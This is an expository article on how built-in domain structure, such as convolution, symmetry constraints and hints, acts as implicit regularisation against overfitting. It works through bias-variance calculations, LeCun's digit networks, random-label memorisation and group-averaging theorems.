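# How built-in structure reduces overfitting: domain constraints as implicit regularisation

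## Overfitting and the ways to limit it

A machine-learning program, or learner, searches a family of functions for one that reproduces the labels on a set of example inputs, then applies that function to new inputs. It overfits when it also fits accidents in the examples, such as measurement noise, which increases its error on new inputs. One remedy is to penalise complicated functions, whatever the task. Another is to build in a known fact about the task, such as that a handwritten 7 is still a 7 when shifted to the left, or that a collision conserves momentum. A learner that has to respect such a fact has fewer wrong functions to choose from, so it should need fewer examples.

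### A curve through ten points

Suppose the true relation is a straight line through the origin, and we measure labels at ten evenly spaced inputs, placed symmetrically around zero. Each label is the true value plus random noise of variance 1. We fit two curves by least squares, choosing the coefficients that minimise the average squared gap between the curve and the labels. One curve is a straight line with two coefficients (slope and intercept), and the other is a polynomial of degree nine, which has ten.

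Training error is the average squared gap between a curve and the labels used to fit it. Test error is the same quantity on new measurements. The degree-nine curve passes through all ten points, so its training error is zero, but it has also fitted the noise in the labels. Statisticians call this kind of exact fit interpolation.

The noise in ten labels is a random vector in ten-dimensional space, with variance 1 in each direction. A least-squares curve with p coefficients can fit the noise in p of those directions, so on average it absorbs a share p/10 of the noise. Its expected training error is therefore 1 − p/10. On fresh measurements at the same ten inputs, its expected test error is 1 + p/10. The 1 comes from the new noise, which no curve could predict, and the p/10 comes from the training noise that the curve fitted.

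| Curve | Coefficients | Expected training error | Expected test error | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Degree-nine polynomial | 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The last column, excess risk, is the expected error on new data beyond what noise makes unavoidable. The degree-nine curve fits the training data perfectly but has five times the excess risk of the line. The gap is much larger between the measured inputs. Halfway between the first two points, the variance of the curve's height across sets of measurements is about 38, compared with about 0.3 for the line.

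### Bias and variance

For squared error, excess risk splits exactly into two parts:

excess risk = (average fit − truth)² + variance of the fit

with both terms averaged over the inputs. "Average fit" means the average over many imagined training samples. The first term is the squared bias, which comes from whatever the model cannot represent or is pushed away from. Variance measures how much the fit changes with the sample. In the table above both curves can represent the truth, so all of the excess risk is variance.

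Suppose instead that the true relation is slightly curved, and that the best possible straight line misses it by 0.3 in mean square. The line's excess risk is now 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The degree-nine polynomial can follow the curve but still has an excess risk of 1.0, so the line predicts better even though it has the wrong shape. With a hundred measurements, ten at each input, the line's excess risk is 0.32 and the polynomial's is 0.10, so the polynomial now predicts better, because more data reduces variance but not this kind of bias.

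The same trade-off appears in less artificial learners. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009), in *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, simulated a task in which each input contributes to the answer separately, with no interactions, and fitted it with sums of small decision trees. Trees with a single split, which cannot express interactions, had the lowest test error. Larger trees could fit interactions that the task did not contain, which increased their variance. In another simulation, they fitted neural networks, functions built from layers of simple units with adjustable weights, to 100 examples. When the target was a sum of two S-shaped curves, the same shape that the network's units compute, a network with two hidden units had an error close to the minimum set by the noise. When the target was a spherically symmetric bump in ten dimensions, the networks did worse than always predicting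 the average, and adding units increased the error further.

### Explicit and implicit regularisation

Regularisation is the general name for whatever steers a learner away from overfitted solutions. Explicit regularisation is a term or procedure added to training for that purpose. Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, write the usual form as

minimise: error on the training data + λ × C(weights)

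where C measures the size of the network in some sense and λ sets how much that counts against fitting the data. Weight decay takes C to be the sum of the squared weights, so that training shrinks all of them towards zero. Early stopping adds no term. It tracks the error on a held-out validation sample and ends training where that error is lowest.

Weight decay can be very effective at limiting overfitting. In the two-curve simulation of Hastie and colleagues, networks without it overfitted increasingly as the number of hidden units rose to ten. With weight decay set to λ = 0.1, the overfitting disappeared at every size they tried.

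Implicit regularisation is a preference for some solutions over others that doesn't come from an added penalty. It can come from the architecture or from the path gradient descent takes to a solution as it repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. People disagree about whether a restriction that a designer chose on purpose should count as "implicit". The cases that come from gradient descent are more puzzling. Parhi and Nowak note that among the many weight settings that fit the data perfectly, gradient descent often finds one that works well on new data, even without an explicit penalty.

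Weight decay uses no information about the task, so it pulls the weights towards zero even where the right function needs large ones. This lowers variance but adds some bias. Constraints based on knowledge of the task might lower variance while adding less bias.

### Where structure enters a learner

A structural prior is knowledge about the task built into a learner. It can go into the architecture, the training loss or the prediction rule.

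A convolutional network is the standard example of structure built into the architecture. Its basic part is a filter, a small grid of weights that multiplies a patch of pixels and adds up the results. The network reuses each filter at every position in the image, so a filter that detects a stroke in the top left corner also detects it everywhere else. This reuse is a hard constraint, which means that every function the model can represent satisfies it exactly.

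Structure is usually added to the training loss as a penalty. Suppose a network predicts the velocities of two carts after they collide. The collision does not change their total momentum, so the designer adds λ × (momentum before − momentum after)² to the training error. This soft constraint discourages violations but does not prevent them. Computing the penalty requires only the starting state and the network's prediction, so the network can also train on collisions whose outcomes nobody measured.

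The prediction rule applies after training. A model that reads handwritten dates may give its highest score to a month of 13. The rule can exclude invalid labels and choose the highest-scoring label that remains, which gives a valid month without changing the model's weights.

The same piece of knowledge can often go in at any of these points. In the example with ten measurements, someone might know that the true curve is odd, meaning that f(−x) = −f(x). Keeping only the odd powers of the degree-nine polynomial leaves five coefficients, and the excess risk falls from 1.0 to 0.5. Bias stays at zero because the true line through the origin is odd. A penalty on (g(x) + g(−x))², where g is the fitted curve, approaches the same result as its weight grows. A third option is to fit all ten coefficients as usual and then replace g(x) by (g(x) − g(−x))/2, which in this example gives exactly the same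 curve as dropping the even powers. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods* (Elesedy, 2021) studies feature averaging, a close relative of that last step, which trains a model normally and then averages its output over all the transformations that should make no difference. The three methods do not always agree this closely, and in a large network they can differ a lot in how much computation they need.

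### Early work on built-in structure

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a learner without bias cannot generalise. He used "bias" more broadly than statisticians do. Gordon and Desjardins quote his definition of it as any ground for preferring one generalisation to another "other than strict consistency with the instances".

To predict labels for inputs it has not seen, a learner needs some assumption beyond its examples. Three yes/no features, for instance, give eight possible inputs and 256 ways to label them yes or no. Five labelled examples rule out all but eight of those labellings. On each of the three unseen inputs, four of the remaining labellings give yes and four give no, so the examples provide no basis for predicting the label. If the learner assumes that the label copies one of the features, a single example with features yes, no, no and label yes shows that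 it copies the first. If that assumption is false, the same example leads the learner to a wrong rule.

By the late 1980s researchers were relating generalisation to network size. In *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, Baum and Haussler derived bounds on how many random examples a network of a given size needs to generalise. At Bell Labs, *Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1988) described learning as reducing a network's entropy, roughly the variety of functions its architecture can produce. In simulations on a small artificial task, limiting each intermediate unit to a narrow part of the input lowered that entropy before training, and generalisation improved systematically.

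The best-known experiment of the period is Yann LeCun's 1989 comparison of five digit-recognition networks. He trained them on 320 images of 16 × 16 pixels and tested them on another 160. Hastie and colleagues reproduce his results. A link is a connection between units. A weight is a number that training can set independently, and several links may share a weight.

| Network | Structure | Links | Weights | Test accuracy |
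|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net-1 | No hidden layer | 2,570 | 2,570 | 80.0% |
| Net-2 | 12 hidden units, each connected to every pixel | 3,214 | 3,214 | 87.0% |
| Net-3 | Two hidden layers, each unit connected to a small patch | 1,226 | 1,226 | 88.5% |
| Net-4 | As Net-3, with shared weights in the first hidden layer | 2,266 | 1,132 | 94.0% |
| Net-5 | Shared weights in both hidden layers | 5,194 | 1,060 | 98.4% |

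The first hidden layer of Net-4 has two grids of 8 × 8 units, 128 in all, and each unit takes input from a 3 × 3 patch. Counting one offset per unit, the layer has 128 × 10 = 1,280 links. The 64 units in each grid share one set of nine patch weights, so the layer has only 18 patch weights and 128 offsets to learn, 146 numbers in total.

All five networks classified the training set perfectly, but their accuracy on new images varied by 18 points. LeCun took the result as evidence that fewer free parameters mean better generalisation. The table only partly supports this. Net-2 has more weights than Net-1 but scores seven points higher, and Net-5 has just 72 fewer than Net-4 but scores over four points higher. Every network also had over three times as many weights as there were training images, so judging by the count alone, all of them should have generalised poorly. The constraints on the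 weights seem to have mattered at least as much as their number, and theorists of convolutional networks have since made this question much more precise.

The experiment was small. Each test image accounts for 0.6 of a percentage point, and the standard error on an accuracy of 87% is about 2.7 points, so the results don't show a clear difference between Net-2 and Net-3. The accuracies are also the best that each network reached during training, which slightly overstates all of them. LeCun drew twelve examples of each digit, shifted each drawing to four horizontal positions to make 480 images, and then divided these at random. If he divided them image by image, about 97% of the test images had a shifted copy of the same drawing in the training set. The test would then have mostly measured whether a network could recognise a familiar drawing in a new position, which is very nearly what weight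 sharing is designed to do. The result is good evidence that structure helps when it matches the task, but weaker evidence of how large the gain would be on a stranger's handwriting.

LeCun's method required a new architecture for each kind of knowledge, and Hastie and colleagues estimated that Net-5 took many person-years of effort. In *A Method for Learning from Hints*, Abu-Mostafa (1992) looked for a more routine method. He defines a hint as any property that the target function is known to have, or formally, as a set of functions that includes the target. Each hint has its own error measure. For an invariance, where two inputs x and x′ should receive the same answer, the measure is (g(x) − g(x′))², where g is the learned function. For a function that should never decrease, it is the squared size of any drop, or zero if there is none. The learner can generate any number of such pairs without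 labels, and it minimises a weighted sum of all the errors. The ordinary training examples count as one more hint.

Abu-Mostafa wrote that building a property in directly, where feasible, realises "the full benefit of the hint". He intended his penalties for the many cases where this is not feasible, and his later review, *Hints* (1995), describes the penalties as compatible with other regularisation techniques.

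He did require every error measure to be zero for a perfect solution. Weight decay doesn't meet this condition, because the right function almost never has weights of zero and is therefore penalised too. A hint penalises the right function only if the hint is false. This mismatch between a constraint and the task is called misspecification. Enough data can outweigh the error if the constraint is soft, but a hard constraint rules out the right function regardless of the number of examples.

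## In what sense a constraint is regularisation: one problem worked through

A linear problem small enough to solve by hand shows how much weight decay and built-in structure each reduce error, and how much error the structure adds when it is false.

The label is a weighted sum of ten features plus noise of variance 1. The squared entries of the true weight vector w* sum to 1. The features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so the excess risk of an estimate ŵ is its squared distance from w*. We choose the n training inputs so that the feature columns of the data table are orthogonal and each have squared length n. Least squares then gives an unbiased estimate of each weight, with variance 1/n.

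### Three estimates from twenty examples

With n = 20, least squares has an excess risk of 10 × 1/20 = 0.5.

With weight decay of strength λ, added here to the sum of the squared errors, the solution in this design is the least-squares estimate multiplied by n/(n + λ), so

excess risk = (λ/(n + λ))² + (n/(n + λ))² × 10/n

The first term is squared bias, because the shrunken weights are too small on average, and the second is variance. The total is lowest at λ = 10, where the weights shrink to two thirds of their least-squares values and the excess risk is 0.111 + 0.222 = 0.333. Choosing λ = 10 requires knowing the length of w*, so in practice people tune λ on validation data and do slightly worse.

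Now suppose the ten true weights are equal and the designer knows it. The learner only has to estimate the common weight, which it does by averaging the ten least-squares weights. This keeps the part of the least-squares estimate that lies along the direction (1, 1, …, 1) and discards the other nine directions. The remaining direction contributes a variance of 1/20 and there is no bias, so the excess risk is 0.05. Least squares without the constraint would need 200 examples to do as well.

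Weight decay removed a third of the excess risk, while the constraint removed nine tenths. Weight decay did less because it shrinks all ten directions by the same factor, including the one that contains the true solution.

### When the weights are not equal

Split w* into a part along (1, 1, …, 1) and a remainder with squared length b². The hard constraint sets the remainder to zero whatever the data, so its excess risk is b² + 1/n, against 10/n for least squares. It therefore helps if b² is below 9/n. In general, a hard constraint beats least squares if the squared error it introduces is smaller than

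noise variance × number of directions removed / n

A threshold of the same kind applies to learners built on a slightly wrong differential equation.

At n = 20 the break-even point is b² = 0.45. Five weights of 0.447 and five of 0.022 give that value, so even when the weights are this far from equal, assuming they are equal gives the same excess risk as least squares. With 200 examples the break-even point falls to 0.045, which corresponds to five weights of 0.376 and five of 0.242. Weight decay is harder to beat than least squares. At n = 20 its excess risk is 0.333 whatever the direction of w*, so the hard constraint does worse than weight decay once b² exceeds 0.283.

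A soft constraint penalises the squared differences between the weights and their mean, so it shrinks only the nine directions that the hard constraint excludes. If five weights are 0.4 and five are 0.2, then b² = 0.1 and the hard constraint has an excess risk of 0.15. The best soft penalty has strength 9/b² = 90 and multiplies the components in the nine excluded directions by 20/110. Its excess risk is 0.132, of which 0.05 comes from the free direction, and 0.067 from bias and 0.015 from variance in the excluded directions.

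At the other extreme, five weights of 0.316 and five of −0.316 average to zero, so b² = 1 and the constraint is entirely false. The hard version then has an excess risk of 1.05, which is twice the risk with no constraint and slightly more than the risk of predicting zero for every input.

| Method | n = 20, b² = 0 | n = 20, b² = 0.1 | n = 20, b² = 1 | n = 200, b² = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
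| Weight decay, λ = 10 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.048 |
| Hard constraint | 0.050 | 0.150 | 1.050 | 0.105 |
| Soft constraint, best strength | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.360 | 0.036 |

With b² = 0.1, ten times more data moves the hard constraint from second place to last, because its error from bias stays at 0.1 while the variance of the other methods falls.

In the third column, the constraint is completely false, yet a soft version of it still beats least squares (0.360), as does any strength below about 33. A weak penalty lowers variance in proportion to λ but adds bias only in proportion to λ², so a small enough penalty always helps, whatever it penalises. A drop in test error after adding a soft constraint is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the constraint is true. The natural control is weight decay, which does better than the soft constraint in this column.

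### The common form

All of these methods minimise

sum of squared errors + λ wᵀMw

where M is a symmetric matrix and wᵀMw is the sum of all products wᵢwⱼ, each multiplied by the entry Mᵢⱼ. Weight decay has M equal to the identity matrix. The equal-weights penalty has 0.9 on the diagonal of M and −0.1 everywhere else, which makes wᵀMw the sum of squared deviations from the mean weight. A hard constraint is the limit as λ goes to infinity. In a direction where M has strength m, the solution is the least-squares estimate times n/(n + λm).

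Abu-Mostafa's hints often take this form too. In a linear model, his invariance penalty for a pair of inputs x and x′ is quadratic in the weights, with Mᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ). His penalty for a function that should never decrease does not take this form, because it applies only to drops. Neural networks are not linear in their weights, so the form is at best an approximation near a particular solution.

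The penalty can also express a belief about the weights. Suppose that before seeing any data we give the true weights a normal distribution centred on zero, with variance 1/(λm) in a direction of strength m. If the noise has variance 1, the weights that minimise the penalised error are then the most probable ones given the data. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review for particle physicists, likewise describes penalties as priors on the parameters.

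This reading explains why these penalty strengths work best. With λ = 10, each weight has prior variance 0.1, so the expected squared length of the whole vector is 1, which is correct. With a penalty of 90 on nine directions, the expected squared length of the remainder is 9/90 = 0.1, which is also correct. A hard constraint sets the prior variance to zero in the excluded directions, so no amount of data can move the estimate in those directions.

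The factor n/(n + λm) is 1 in a direction the data can move freely and 0 in a direction they cannot move at all. Adding up the factors gives the effective dimension. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, writes it for a general problem as

effective dimension = Σ κᵢ/(κᵢ + α)

where α is the strength of the penalty and the κᵢ are the eigenvalues of a matrix that measures how firmly the data determine each direction. Here there are ten eigenvalues, all equal to n. When the penalty differs between directions, each direction has its own α.

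| Method | Effective dimension, n = 20 | Effective dimension, n = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 10 | 10 |
| Weight decay, λ = 10 | 6.7 | 9.5 |
| Soft constraint, strength 90 | 2.6 | 7.2 |
| Hard constraint | 1 | 1 |

In this problem, the expected test error exceeds the expected training error by exactly 2/n times the effective dimension. For the hard constraint at n = 20, that gap is 0.1, whether the constraint is true or false. When b² = 1, the hard constraint is the worst method in the table even though it barely overfits, with a training error of 1.95 and a test error of 2.05.

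Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, make the same point about classical learning theory. Its theorems guarantee that the gap between training and test error is small if the class of models is simple enough, but they don't guarantee that the class contains a good model. Whether it does depends on what people know about the task.

### Two meanings of "implicit"

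A programmer can write the equal-weights learner as a model with one weight and no penalty, or as a model with ten weights and an infinite penalty on differences between them. The two models make identical predictions, but only the second has a regularisation term in its loss, so researchers understandably disagree about whether to call equal weighting a constraint or regularisation.

Parhi and Nowak count constraints on the architecture as implicit regularisation. So does *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization* (2018), which says that researchers have used the terms "explicit" and "implicit" regularisation "subjectively and inconsistently", and reserves "explicit" for techniques designed solely to limit a model's capacity. Duarte and colleagues group restrictions of the model class with penalties, and use "implicit" only for early stopping and the optimiser's effects. The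 narrowest usage is in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Dynamics in Neural Networks with Exponential Spline Activations* (2026), which contrasts an added penalty with the optimiser's dynamics and leaves architecture out.

The distinction between a restriction and an optimiser's preference matters because a restriction permanently removes functions, while a preference leaves them all available and affects the result only when several solutions fit the data about equally well.

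Two weights and one training example are enough to show such a preference. Let the features be (2, 1) and the label 5. Every pair of weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fits perfectly. The gradient of the error is a multiple of the input, so gradient descent that starts at zero can only move along (2, 1). It stops at w = (2, 1), the shortest weight vector that fits. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) gives the general argument for linear models. Adding a vanishingly small amount of weight decay would give the same result. Forcing the weights to be equal would give (5/3, 5/3) instead.

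Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, 2014) found signs of a similar preference in neural networks. They trained networks with one hidden layer on small images of digits and everyday objects, without explicit regularisation, and kept adding hidden units. For 50,000 digits, 32 units were enough to bring the training error to zero. The test error kept falling as the networks grew beyond that size, even when they had more weights than training examples, whereas it should have risen if size controlled overfitting.

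To rule out the possibility that larger networks did better because they could represent the truth better, they relabelled the images with the outputs of a small trained network, which every larger network could represent exactly. The test error still fell with network size, even after they replaced 5% of those labels with random ones. Weight decay brought only a slight improvement. Most of the weight settings that let a large network fit its training data perfectly would give terrible results on new data, so they concluded that the optimiser was biased towards low-complexity solutions, perhaps ones with small weights.

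The experiments show that some preference exists, but not that it comes from the optimiser. A different optimiser, conjugate gradient on the full training set, gave almost the same results. Wilson argues that the optimiser's bias is not needed. He cites work in which researchers drew random weights until they found a setting that fitted the training data, and the resulting networks generalised competitively with ordinarily trained ones. On his account, the good solutions of a large network occupy far more of the weight space than the bad ones, which would make the preference a property of the architecture.

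### Estimating a preference from a trained network

*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure such preferences. At the minimum of a penalised loss, the gradient of the training error and the gradient of the penalty cancel. In the ten-weight example with weight decay, the gradient of half the summed squared error at the solution is −10ŵ. Someone with only the data and the final weights could compute that gradient, compare it with ŵ and recover λ = 10.

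Rudoler and colleagues apply the same logic to training runs that had no penalty. They assume that the final weights minimise the training error plus some unknown penalty. They then pick a family of candidate penalties and look for the one whose gradient comes closest to cancelling the gradient of the training error.

Early stopping is a good test because we can predict the answer from theory. In the ten-weight example, we run gradient descent from zero on half the mean squared error, with step size 0.1. After t steps, the weights equal the least-squares estimate times 1 − 0.9ᵗ. After ten steps this factor is 0.651, the same as for weight decay with λ = 10.7. In more complicated designs, the equivalent penalty is a quadratic form whose matrix depends on the data and shrinks during training.

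Rudoler and colleagues tested this on a regression with ten weights and 1,000 examples, stopped after 500 steps. The penalty matrix has 55 free entries, but one training run gives only ten equations. They therefore combined runs on several simulated datasets and recovered the predicted matrix. With a single run, they could fit only the diagonal, but retraining with that diagonal penalty and no early stopping still gave the same weights as the original run.

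The method did less well on dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Weight decay accounted for only a small part of the gradient in the digit classifiers, and networks retrained with the fitted amount of weight decay instead of dropout did not match the original test performance. So for networks used in practice, the method can show that a proposed penalty is inadequate but may not find the right one.

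It also separates the two meanings of "implicit". In the ten-weight model, the equal-weights estimate satisfies the constraint exactly, so the gradient of the equal-weights penalty is zero there at any finite strength λ. The gradient of the training error is generally not zero in the nine excluded directions, so no finite λ can make the two gradients cancel.

### Same functions, different fit

Architecture can also change which solution gradient descent reaches, even if it doesn't change the set of available functions. For example, suppose a classifier has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and one training example with features (2, 1) and label +1. The loss is the exponential of minus the score. It approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, so only the direction in which they grow matters. Gradient descent on w₁ and w₂ drives them towards the ratio 2 : 1.

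Now suppose we write each weight as a product, w₁ = u₁v₁ and w₂ = u₂v₂, start all four factors at the same small positive value, and run gradient descent on the factors. The gradient for u₁ is proportional to v₁, and the gradient for v₁ is proportional to u₁, so each weight grows at a rate proportional to its own size. The early lead of w₁ compounds, and the direction approaches (1, 0), so the classifier almost completely ignores the second feature. The model can still represent every pair of weights, and the data and the algorithm are the same as before.

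Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues proved that convolution has this effect in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (2018). They studied networks without nonlinearities, in which each filter is as wide as the input and the last layer is fully connected. These networks can compute any linear function, as fully connected linear networks can. They compared the solutions that gradient descent reaches with each kind of network on linearly separable data.

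Fully connected networks of any depth converge to the maximum-margin classifier. This is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. A network with one convolutional layer instead minimises the sum of the amplitudes of the waves that make up the weight vector, which favours vectors built from few frequencies. Convolution multiplies frequency components, so the network stores each frequency as a product, just like u₁v₁ above. More layers mean longer products and a stronger preference for few frequencies. (Weight decay applied to products of weights has a related effect, and Parhi and Nowak show that in networks of rectified linear units it favours solutions with few active units.)

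Whether this preference helps depends on the task. For a row of 100 pixels, a weight vector of length 1 that consists of a single wave has a total amplitude of about 1.4. A weight vector of the same length that reads a single pixel contains every frequency equally and has a total amplitude of 10. Gradient descent on the convolutional network therefore favours the wave, which is unhelpful if the label depends on one pixel.

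The theorem assumes that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients settle into fixed directions. With more than one convolutional layer, it guarantees only a stationary point of the corresponding problem, which need not be the best solution. Filters in practical networks are also much narrower than the input. Gunasekar and colleagues expect nonlinear networks to have a related but different implicit bias.

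A parallel result concerns locality, the tendency of convolutional networks to rely on nearby pixels. Researchers usually attribute it to what the architecture can express. *Implicit Regularization in Hierarchical Tensor Factorization and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) argues that gradient-based training also adds a preference for local dependencies.

A designer who builds in a convolution therefore restricts the available functions and, perhaps unintentionally, also changes which of the remaining functions training tends to select. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly defines implicit regularisation as a preference that depends on the parameterisation as well as on the algorithm, its starting point and its path. It also warns that implicit regularisation does not guarantee good generalisation.

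### Networks that can fit random labels

The equal-weights constraint worked by leaving the learner too little freedom to fit the noise, but convolutional networks still have enough freedom to fit it. Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of all 50,000 training images in CIFAR10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, with random ones, so that there was no relationship between image and label to learn. They then trained several standard networks with the settings they had used for the true labels.

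| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Same, with weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 85.75% | 86.03% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 76.07% | 77.36% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0% | 52.39% | 53.35% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 50.51% | 50.39% |

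All four networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly. The convolutional ones even did so when the images were random pixels. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

The structure did not prevent this because a constraint such as shift invariance conflicts with random labels only if the training set contains an image and a shifted copy of it with different labels. Otherwise, a network with 1.6 million weights has ample capacity to store 50,000 labels and still satisfy the constraint.

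Zhang and colleagues concluded that the architecture is not "a sufficient regularizer", which is right in the sense that structure did not stop the networks from memorising. But Inception and the three-layer fully connected network have similar numbers of weights and can both fit any labels, yet their test accuracies on the true labels differ by 33 points. Weight decay, at the strength used, never added more than 1.3 points to test accuracy. If structure does not prevent bad fits, it must work by changing which of the many perfect fits the learner finds.

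A linear example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 1,000 weights, 50 noise-free examples with independent normal features, and a true weight vector of length 1. The shortest vector that fits the examples has an expected excess risk of 1 − 50/1,000 = 0.95. A correct constraint that removes 900 directions leaves 100, which is still enough to fit any 50 labels, and lowers the expected excess risk to 1 − 50/100 = 0.5. With noise of variance 1, however, the same constraint raises the expected excess risk from 1.00 to 1.52, because a learner with only twice as many directions as examples needs large weights to fit the noise exactly.

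The comparison of the four networks does not isolate the effect of convolution, because Inception also has batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, and lost almost four points without it. Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives clearer evidence because it involved no gradient descent. They solved directly for an exact fit, using a Gaussian kernel, a standard measure of similarity between images. On raw CIFAR10 pixels, the test error was 46%. When they first passed the images through a layer of convolutional filters with random, untrained weights, it fell to 17%. Adding a penalty on the squared weights lowered it to 15%, so most of the improvement came from the convolutional structure.

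They also found that smaller weights do not predict better generalisation when the representations differ. On handwritten digits, preprocessing with wavelets (short, localised wave patterns) cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%, but the length of the shortest weight vector that fit the data rose from about 220 to 390. A preference for small weights means something different in each representation, and structure determines the representation.

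### The case for soft constraints

Wilson thinks there was never much of a puzzle in the random-label results. A flexible model with a preference for simple functions will fit simple data with a simple function, and random labels with a complicated one. He supports this with an old theorem. Before seeing the data, assign every function in a countable set a probability P. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

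error on new data ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

For a function that takes K bits to describe, we can set P to roughly 2⁻ᴷ. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, if a network fits the training data and compresses to 1,000 bits, the second term is 0.083, so its error on new data is at most 8.3%. Storing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, which raises the second term to 1.07. An upper limit of 107% on the error guarantees nothing. The theorem can therefore give a useful limit for real labels but not for random ones, although the same network can fit both. For real networks the limits are looser than in this made-up case but still informative. Wilson cites one of 16.6% for a network with millions of weights on CIFAR10.

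Structure enters through the description length. The architecture counts as given, so a function that an architecture expresses economically needs fewer bits.

Sterkenburg and colleagues are sceptical of explanations that appeal to the simplicity of individual models. They argue that no theorem connects such simplicity with generalisation, and that the word "simplicity" hides a substantive assumption. Wilson does have a theorem, but it holds for any P chosen in advance, and it certifies a short description only once someone has found one that fits. It gives no reason to expect a given task to have a short description. For photographs, shift invariance is such a reason, and it is a fact about photographs. The objection is therefore stronger against a general preference for simplicity than against a constraint that somebody can defend on its merits.

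Wilson also concludes that hard constraints are unnecessary in practice and arguably undesirable. He prefers to start with a flexible model and penalise departures from the expected structure. One of his examples is a degree-15 polynomial with a penalty that increases with the power of x, which is the common form above with a diagonal M. On three simulated problems, the penalised polynomial matched or outperformed both a quadratic and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial at every training set size.

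Wilson describes a softened convolutional network in the same spirit, a fully connected network with a penalty on every weight that a convolutional network would lack and on every difference between weights that it would share. A more practical method, residual pathway priors, places an unconstrained layer beside a constrained one and gives the constrained one the larger prior variance. He reports that a soft preference for rotational symmetry worked as well as exact symmetry on molecules, where the symmetry holds, and much better where the symmetry was only approximate or absent.

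The ten-weight example mostly supports his view. If the weights are equal, softening the constraint to strength 90 raises the excess risk at n = 20 only from 0.05 to 0.065. If the constraint is entirely false, softening it to the same strength lowers the excess risk from 1.05 to 0.73. That is still worse than least squares, so softening gives little protection when data are scarce and the penalty is strong. With 200 examples, the false constraint gives an excess risk of 0.12 if soft and 1.005 if hard.

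The example leaves out the amount of computation required. A single 3 × 3 filter that maps a 32 × 32 image to another of the same size has nine weights. The fully connected layer that would replace it in Wilson's softened network, which he calls naive, has 1,048,576 weights.

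## Symmetry: how much data a known invariance saves

The equal-weights constraint in the ten-weight example is a symmetry because reordering the features leaves the prediction unchanged. Theorists have calculated quite precisely how much data symmetries save. In linear models, the saving depends on how many weights the symmetry removes. In more flexible models, it can be as large as the number of transformations, although the full saving may appear only with a great deal of data.

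### Groups, orbits and averaging

A square microscope image of a cell might be labelled with a score for how abnormal the cell is. Rotating the image by 90°, 180° or 270° does not change the correct score. These three rotations and the 0° rotation form a group, which means that doing one after another is the same as doing a single rotation in the set, and that the set contains a rotation that undoes each one. The orbit of an image is the set of images that the group can turn it into, usually four here. A function is invariant if it gives the same value for every image in an orbit. If the task were to draw the cell's outline, the function should instead be equivariant, meaning that the outline rotates with the image.

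Averaging any function over each orbit makes it invariant. Suppose a trained network gives one cell the scores 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3 in its four orientations. The mean is 0.6, and the remainders are 0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.3, which average to zero. Doing this for every orbit splits the network's function into an invariant part and a part that averages to zero over each orbit.

If the right score is t in every orientation, the network's mean squared error over the four images is (0.6 − t)² + 0.05. The 0.05 is the mean square of the remainders and doesn't depend on t. The averaged network's error is only the first term, (0.6 − t)². So when the target is symmetric, the part that averages to zero can only add error. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) prove this for any predictor and any training method in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*. Practitioners often get part of this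 benefit by averaging over a few random transformations at test time. With m random turns, 1/m of the 0.05 remains on average.

The theorem requires every orientation of an input to be equally likely. Otherwise, averaging can increase the error. If a network is exactly right on upright images and too high by 1 in the other three orientations, its average is too high by 0.75 everywhere, so averaging would raise the squared error on a test set of upright images from 0 to 0.56. If all images are upright, both in training and in use, rotation invariance saves no data, because each orbit appears at only one point and invariance doesn't restrict how the function varies from one orbit to another.

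### The saving in a linear model

For linear regression, Elesedy and Zaidi calculate how large the part that averages to zero will be. They assume that:

- the d features are independent and normal, with equal variance;
- the target is linear and invariant, with independent noise of variance σ² added to the labels;
- the transformations preserve lengths, as permutations, rotations and reflections do;
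- the learner uses least squares, and takes the shortest weight vector if several fit equally well.

With more than d + 1 examples, averaging the fitted function over the group then lowers its expected error by

σ² × dim A / (n − d − 1)

where A is the space of weight vectors that average to zero over the group, and dim A is its dimension.

With ten features and all permutations, A consists of the directions that the equal-weights constraint removes, so dim A = 9. For 31 examples and noise of variance 1, averaging reduces the excess risk by 9/20 = 0.45, from 10/20 = 0.5 for least squares alone to 0.05. The ten-weight example gave the same figures with 20 examples. Eleven more are needed here because the inputs are random, so the feature columns are not exactly orthogonal.

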